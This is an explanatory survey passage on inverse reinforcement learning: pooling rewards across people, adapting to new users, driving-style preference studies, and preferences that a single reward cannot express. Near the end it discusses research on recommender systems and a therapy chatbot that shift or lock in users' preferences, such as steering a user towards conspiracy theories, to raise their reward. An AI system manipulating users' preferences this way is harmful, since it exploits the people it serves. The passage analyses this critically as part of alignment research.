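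Some demonstrations don't show which group the demonstrator belongs to. On an empty motorway, for example, a cautious driver and a hurried one may behave identically. In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) argue that existing methods fail to learn the underlying rewards when a demonstration fits several of them, and propose a clustering method for such data.

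### Partial pooling

A second approach, which Arora and Doshi discuss alongside grouping as multi-task IRL, gives each person their own reward but assumes that these rewards come from a common distribution. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, infer the distribution and the individual rewards together. In one of their models, each demonstration also has its own consistency parameter, which plays the role of β. If most people's rewards appear similar, the method estimates a similar reward for someone with only a few observations.

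In tests on artificial demonstrators, each of which gave one 50-step demonstration in a random environment, a model that let rewards differ between demonstrators lost less reward than a version that assumed one common reward. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators. The common-reward version got slightly worse as demonstrators were added, because it didn't account for the growing number of differences between them.

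A simple case shows how such a model combines one person's data with everyone else's. Suppose that people's true weights on some feature follow a normal distribution with variance τ², and that each observation of a person measures their weight with a noise variance of σ². After n observations, the average of a person's own data has a variance of σ²/n. The best estimate is a weighted average of that person's result and the population mean:

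weight on own data = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The estimate relies mainly on the person's own data if people differ a lot or the learner has many observations of this person, and mainly on the population if people are alike or the data is noisy. With τ² = 1, σ² = 5 and n = 5, the formula gives the person's own data a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The weight is 17% with one observation and 80% with 20.

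Now suppose the population mean is 2 and we have five observations of each person. Each person's estimate moves halfway towards 2 on average, so the estimates for unusual people move further than those for typical people.

| True weight | Average estimate | Expected squared error | Error using own data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1 |

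The person with a true weight of −1 dislikes the feature, but the learner's estimate of her weight is positive on average. The learner needs more than ten observations before its average estimate has the right sign. The error in her estimate is also two and a half times what it would be if the learner had ignored everyone else.

Partial pooling still gives about 92% of people a more accurate estimate than their own data alone would, and it halves the average squared error across the population from 1 to 0.5. The other 8%, whose weights lie more than 1.73 from the mean, get a less accurate estimate. Their error still shrinks towards zero as the learner observes them for longer, which it would not do under full pooling.

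The formula also depends on the assumed shape of the population. If half of the people have a weight of +2 and half have −2, the mean is 0 and τ² is 4. With five observations, a person's own data then determine 80% of the estimate, so the estimates for the two groups average +1.6 and −1.6. The learner pulls everyone towards 0, a weight that nobody has. A model with two groups would do better because it pulls people towards the typical weight of their own group.

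### Describing a person with a few numbers

Another way to reduce the data needed from each person is to find a few dimensions along which people differ. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first have the learner infer a reward function for each of several named values, to represent what that value means in a given setting. The learner then describes each person by the weights they give to these values.

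With 100 choices, estimating three weights on shared values instead of 64 separate weights reduces the expected squared error from 2.56 to 0.12, by the same calculation used earlier to compare short and long feature lists. The 0.12 doesn't include any error that arises when the three values can't express a person's reward.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and used no data from real people. They note that in the route-choice task, correlations between the values made it harder to learn how much weight each agent gave them.

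### Adapting to a new person

Data from other people is sometimes of little use. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider wearable robots that help people move. The same control setting has different physical effects on different people, and the device can measure a setting's effects on a user only by running it on them. Their method therefore simultaneously learns how the settings affect each user's body and which effects that user prefers. After each trial, the user says whether the new setting was better than the previous one. The algorithm then picks the next setting based on how much it should reduce uncertainty about both the effects and the user's preferences.

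In tests with 30 simulated users, this approach needed fewer trials to learn the reward than choosing the most informative comparison under the current model. It could still be a heavy burden on a real person. Park and Collins allow about two minutes per trial, so the 200 trials over which their simulated users adapt to the device would take 400 minutes.

When other people's data is useful, a learner can try to adapt to someone new from a few choices. For in-context adaptation, developers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on sets of choices from many people. They then include a few of a new person's choices in its input, and it predicts that person's other choices without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) found that this can leave a lasting error for people unlike those in the training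 data.

One proof concerns a simplified transformer that averages a person's choices and multiplies the average by fixed numbers. Suppose every comparison is between two options that differ by one unit of a feature. A Boltzmann-rational person who gives that feature a weight of 1 picks the option with more of it 73.1% of the time and the other 26.9%, a difference of 0.46. For someone with a weight of 3, the difference is 0.91. If the transformer has learned to multiply by 2.16, which gives the correct weight for the first person, it will estimate the second person's weight as 1.96 instead of 3, however many choices it is given.

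The paper's introduction extends this result to "expressive transformer architectures", but the proof doesn't cover them. In the example, the choices contain enough information for a nonlinear formula to recover the weight of 3 exactly, even though a fixed multiplier fails.

To address this, the researchers propose recording how long people take to choose. Under a standard model of decision-making, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives a number proportional to the difference in reward. In the example, the results are 0.46/0.23 = 2 and 0.91/0.15 = 6, which have the correct ratio of 1 to 3. The theory takes these averages over many people who have the same reward function and answer the same question, but with real people the learner would first have to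 find out which people have the same one.

The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated choices. Without response times, it predicted 92.5% of choices for people similar to those in training and 69.4% for a different kind of person. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

The gains were smaller with real people. The researchers used recordings of 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. After 16 example choices from participants it hadn't trained on, the model correctly predicted 63.1% of their other choices without response times and 70.5% with them. After four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%, while random guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers treated the held-out participants as a single type, so this test still pooled several people.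 The test also compared two methods of adaptation only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one improves on a single reward for everybody.

### What personalisation leaves unsolved

Fitting a separate reward to each person doesn't help someone who cares about a feature that matters to nobody else. Suppose a passenger with a back injury wants to avoid bumps. If the car doesn't measure bumps, her weights on speed and road type will absorb part of their effect, as with any missing feature. Even if the car does measure them, the learner may describe people only by the few dimensions along which earlier passengers differed. None of those dimensions will involve bumps, so no amount of her data can change the weight on bumps.

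Inferring a separate reward for each person can also mistake differences in how people decide for differences in what they want. In the earlier example of a delayed prize, the impatient person valued the prize at 2.87, but a learner that assumed too high a discount factor inferred 1.11. If a patient person values the prize equally, the same learner will infer 2.87 for him, making it seem that the two have different tastes. Grouping people can lead to the same mistake by putting a driver who brakes late because of slow reactions with drivers who like to follow closely.

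Differences in consistency cause a similar problem. If two people both give the coast a weight of 1, but one has a consistency of β = 1 and the other β = 3, they behave exactly like the two drivers with weights of 1 and 3. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf separate consistency from reward by scaling each person's rewards to add up to 1. This removes the false difference, but the model then can't represent one person caring more about everything than another does.

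Rare groups remain hard to serve even when the learner measures the right feature and knows how people decide. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 gives a weight of 3 to avoiding flashing lights, and everyone else gives it 0. The variance of this weight across the population is then only 0.009. With σ² = 5, partial pooling estimates such a passenger's weight as 0.03 on average after five observations and 1.42 after 500.

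A learner that already has a model of this group can recognise its members much sooner. If someone chooses repeatedly between two otherwise equal routes and avoids the lights 15 times in a row, the probability that she belongs to the group rises from 0.1% to 94%. But the learner needs earlier data from the group to build that model, and a study of 100 people has only about a 10% chance of including a member. A learner that uses a Dirichlet process could create a new group for her, but would have to infer that group's reward from her data alone.

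## Whether a person follows one fixed reward

The errors described so far are all differences between the reward function IRL infers and a person's true reward function, which assumes that she has one. Her "true reward" could mean a compact description of what she does, the quantity her decision process optimises, or what she would endorse on reflection. These may be different reward functions, and IRL can recover one while missing the others.

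### Three readings of a person's reward

Suppose a driver chooses how large a gap to leave behind the car in front. A smaller gap saves time, but being close makes her uneasy. Her reward is −g − c/g, where g is the gap in seconds and c is the weight she gives to closeness, so the best gap is √c. She keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds but believes it is 2 seconds. If someone showed her how far a car travels before it stops, she would decide that 2.5 seconds was right.

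| Reading of her reward | Weight on closeness | Gap that is best under it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of her driving | 1.44 | 1.2 s |
| What her decision process optimises | 4 | 2 s |
| What she would endorse on reflection | 6.25 | 2.5 s |

A learner that assumes she judges gaps correctly infers a weight of 1.44. This predicts her driving perfectly, which is enough for a traffic simulation. A learner that models her misjudgement infers 4. But neither more demonstrations nor a better behavioural model would let a learner infer 6.25, because that weight depends on reflection she hasn't done yet. An automated car that copied her would leave less than half the gap she would choose if she were well informed.

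A description of behaviour is the least demanding of the three. Skalse and Abate relate IRL to revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. Economists can rely on theorems, the best known by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which show that any preferences that satisfy certain axioms of consistency can be represented by a utility function. The theorems don't imply that anyone calculates this function in their head.

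A person may not be optimising anything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, review evidence that people often settle for a good enough option and rely on rules of thumb, partly because many everyday problems are too complex to solve optimally. Suppose another driver always counts two seconds after the car in front passes a post, because an instructor taught him to. A reward with a weight of 4 on closeness correctly describes his gap. If he were in a hurry and each second mattered four times as much, that reward would predict a one-second gap, but he would still count to two.

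Inferring what a person would endorse on reflection is even harder. The learner has to decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine this. What she would endorse may also depend on what she learns while reflecting, and in what order.

### How people drive and how they want a car to drive

Engineers who use IRL to learn driving styles usually assume that people want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator (*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, 2018). Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 traffic situations, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. On a later visit, they rode as passengers through six of these situations, which the researchers combined into four tasks.

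In each task, the students experienced four driving styles in random order: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one style was their own. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery, the other cars and the order of the tasks, and smoothed the recorded steering. They scored how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

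People preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In another task, people on average chose a style that was less defensive than their own. Nine of the 15 people preferred a different style from their own in at least one task.

The students also rated how similar each style was to their own driving. In each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs. The believed and actual styles correlated at only 0.40. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, remarked that the car left more room than they would have.

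The study was small, and its main test treated about 60 choices by the same 15 people as separate data points, so the p-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The students also had only four styles to choose from, which may not have included the one they really wanted.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a simulator with a moving platform and a model of a real rural road. The computer controlled the speed throughout, so the driving styles differed mainly in how the car steered through curves and around oncoming trucks. The table gives the average ratings from the 32 people who completed the study.

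| Style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.34 | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.94 | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Replay of the person's own steering | 6.96 | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.73 | 5.80 | 3.04 |

People rated the passive style significantly higher than their own on all three measures, and only 18% clearly recognised their own driving. However, a replay of someone's driving also reproduces their steering mistakes, and half of the participants had never used a driving simulator before. IRL would treat many of those mistakes as noise, and a car that optimised the learned reward wouldn't repeat them, so the low ratings for the replay don't show how people would have rated a style learned by IRL. Haselberger and colleagues also report that earlier studies conflict, with some finding that people prefer their own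 style.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car's driving style until they were comfortable with it. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and kept larger gaps. The software may account for some of the difference, since a computer can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings.

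Trust may explain part of the difference. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people online how fast they would drive in various conditions and how fast they would want a partly automated car to drive. On average, people wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. The researchers fitted this formula for the difference in km/h:

car's preferred speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 · trust,

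where trust runs from 1 to 5. It predicts a difference of −7.8 km/h for the least trusting people and +0.2 km/h for the most trusting. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation, and people reported their own speeds, which they may misjudge as the students misjudged their style. But if the relationship is causal, people's wishes could change as they get used to automated cars.

None of these studies proves that a person has one reward for driving and another for riding. A passenger can't brake and doesn't know what the car will do next, so a single reward with a feature for who is in control could favour a different style in each case. A learner that only watches a person drive would then learn little about how she wants to be driven, because it never sees her as a passenger. Basu and colleagues conclude that engineers need other kinds of input besides demonstrations, because people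 can show how they drive but perhaps not how they want a car to drive them.

### Preferences that a reward cannot express

A person may have clear and stable wishes that no reward on states and actions can represent. Such a reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the present situation and not on what led to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such rewards can't represent preferences about how events unfold over time.

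Suppose a woman orders either curry or pizza every Friday and wants to alternate between them. If every Friday counts as the same state, a Markovian reward consists of two numbers, x for curry and y for pizza. With a discount factor γ above 0, her wish imposes two conditions:

- Curry followed by pizza must be better than curry twice, so x + γy > x + γx, which means y > x.
- Pizza followed by curry must be better than pizza twice, so y + γx > y + γy, which means x > y.

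No pair of numbers satisfies both. She orders each dish half the time, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that x and y are equal. An assistant using this reward would have no reason to avoid ordering pizza every week.

If the state includes last week's dish, a reward of 1 for choosing the other dish expresses her wish exactly. But the designer has to know what to include in the state. If her wish depended on the last ten dinners, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and the learner would need a way to generalise across them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using reward machines or temporal logic. Reward machines track the stage a task has reached and can give a different reward at each stage. Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions such as "never the same dish twice in a row".

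A longer memory doesn't help when someone can't compare two options. Suppose a man has two job offers, one with better pay and one that does more good, and considers neither better than the other. A small rise in the first salary would improve that offer, but he would still consider neither better. If this meant that the offers had equal value, the first would be equal to the second both before and after the rise. The rise would then be worth nothing to him, even though it improves the offer.

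A single number can't represent his preferences, but two can. He can score each offer separately for pay and for the good it does, and prefer one offer to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. He then prefers the improved offer to the original, but doesn't prefer either to the other job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities with several components as one way to model such preferences. A learner that uses a single number will infer an exchange rate between pay and doing good that he doesn't have.

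### What convergence means when the reward changes

If a person's reward changes over time, more data can make the learner's estimate worse. Suppose the weight she gives a feature drifts at random, typically by 0.02 between choices, and the learner can infer her current weight from each choice with a typical error of 2. The learner then estimates the weight by averaging the values inferred from her most recent choices.

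| Choices in the average | Typical error from noise | Typical error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Last 173 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Last 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The most accurate average uses about 173 choices, and even the best possible weighting of old and new choices would leave an error of about 0.20. If a learner discounts older choices, its typical error therefore settles at a level above zero that depends on how fast the person changes and how noisy her choices are. A learner that weighs all her choices equally estimates an average of her past weights, which may be far from what she wants now.

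A learner can do better if the changes follow a rule. For example, someone's reward for eating may rise with the number of hours since her last meal. The learner can then converge on that rule, which is itself a fixed reward function with the time since her last meal as one of its features.

Shehab and colleagues' method, described earlier, lets the reward change but looks for the fewest changes that explain the behaviour. The methods for grouping different people could also divide one person's record into periods with different rewards. Both approaches need enough data from each period, and neither predicts what the person will want next.

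It may also be unclear whether her reward has changed. Someone who switches from comedies to thrillers may have discovered a taste she always had, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, or may have acquired a new one. Her early choices were mistakes if she always had the taste, but they were right for her at the time if she acquired it later.

### Preferences that a system influences

The problem becomes harder when the system that learns a person's reward can also change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a variable θ to the Markov decision process. θ represents the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

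In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he dislikes them and gives each one a reward of −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further one a reward of +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. Over ten steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time earns −100 + 9 · 100 = 800 by the reward he has at each step, but −1,000 by his original reward.

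Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning effectively maximise the reward of the moment, because they count clicks as they happen. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users like. If it led a user named Bob to like conspiracy theories, IRL applied to his later behaviour would correctly infer that preference but wouldn't reveal that the system had created it.

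Using only the person's initial reward creates a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when learning starts, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would stop wanting them if the system did nothing. Their similar example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

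"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives for a system whose user can change, and finds flaws in all of them. Some lead to undesirable influence, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings. Adding the user's current reward parameters, θ, to the state doesn't settle which of the user's rewards should count. The same numbers can also describe a different situation in which the influence seems desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether it is.

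Asking what someone would endorse may not identify a single reward either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he became one, he would dislike the life and no longer favour having chosen it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves such cases.

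### Preferences built from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to making preferences the target of learning. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a reward function leaves out part of what guides a person's choices. Suppose a driver leaves a large gap because she thinks it inconsiderate to crowd the car in front. In dense traffic, she may leave a smaller gap out of consideration for the people behind her. She acts on the same value in both situations, but a fixed weight on the gap would be wrong in one of them.

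A defender of reward functions could reply that the learner only lacks a feature for traffic density. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, proposing that learners treat evaluative concepts, such as consideration for others, as inputs to decisions. The remaining disagreement is whether a fixed list of measurements can capture such a concept. People apply it to new situations by thinking and arguing about what it requires, and may not know the answer in advance.

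The best defence of a single reward function is that it can be a useful approximation in a limited task. When a robot carries a cup of coffee across a table for someone, the task takes less than a minute and only a few things matter. The person will readily accept a slightly higher path to keep the cup level, and the robot has little opportunity to change what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. They call their arguments relatively brief and not decisive. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose replacing the learned reward with standards for a good assistant, agreed by the people it affects.

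It can be hard to tell in advance whether a task is narrow enough. Many people in the simulator studies preferred a different style of driving once they were passengers, even though driving seems a good candidate. It has a clear goal and measurable features, and researchers have used it to demonstrate IRL since Abbeel and Ng's work in 2004.
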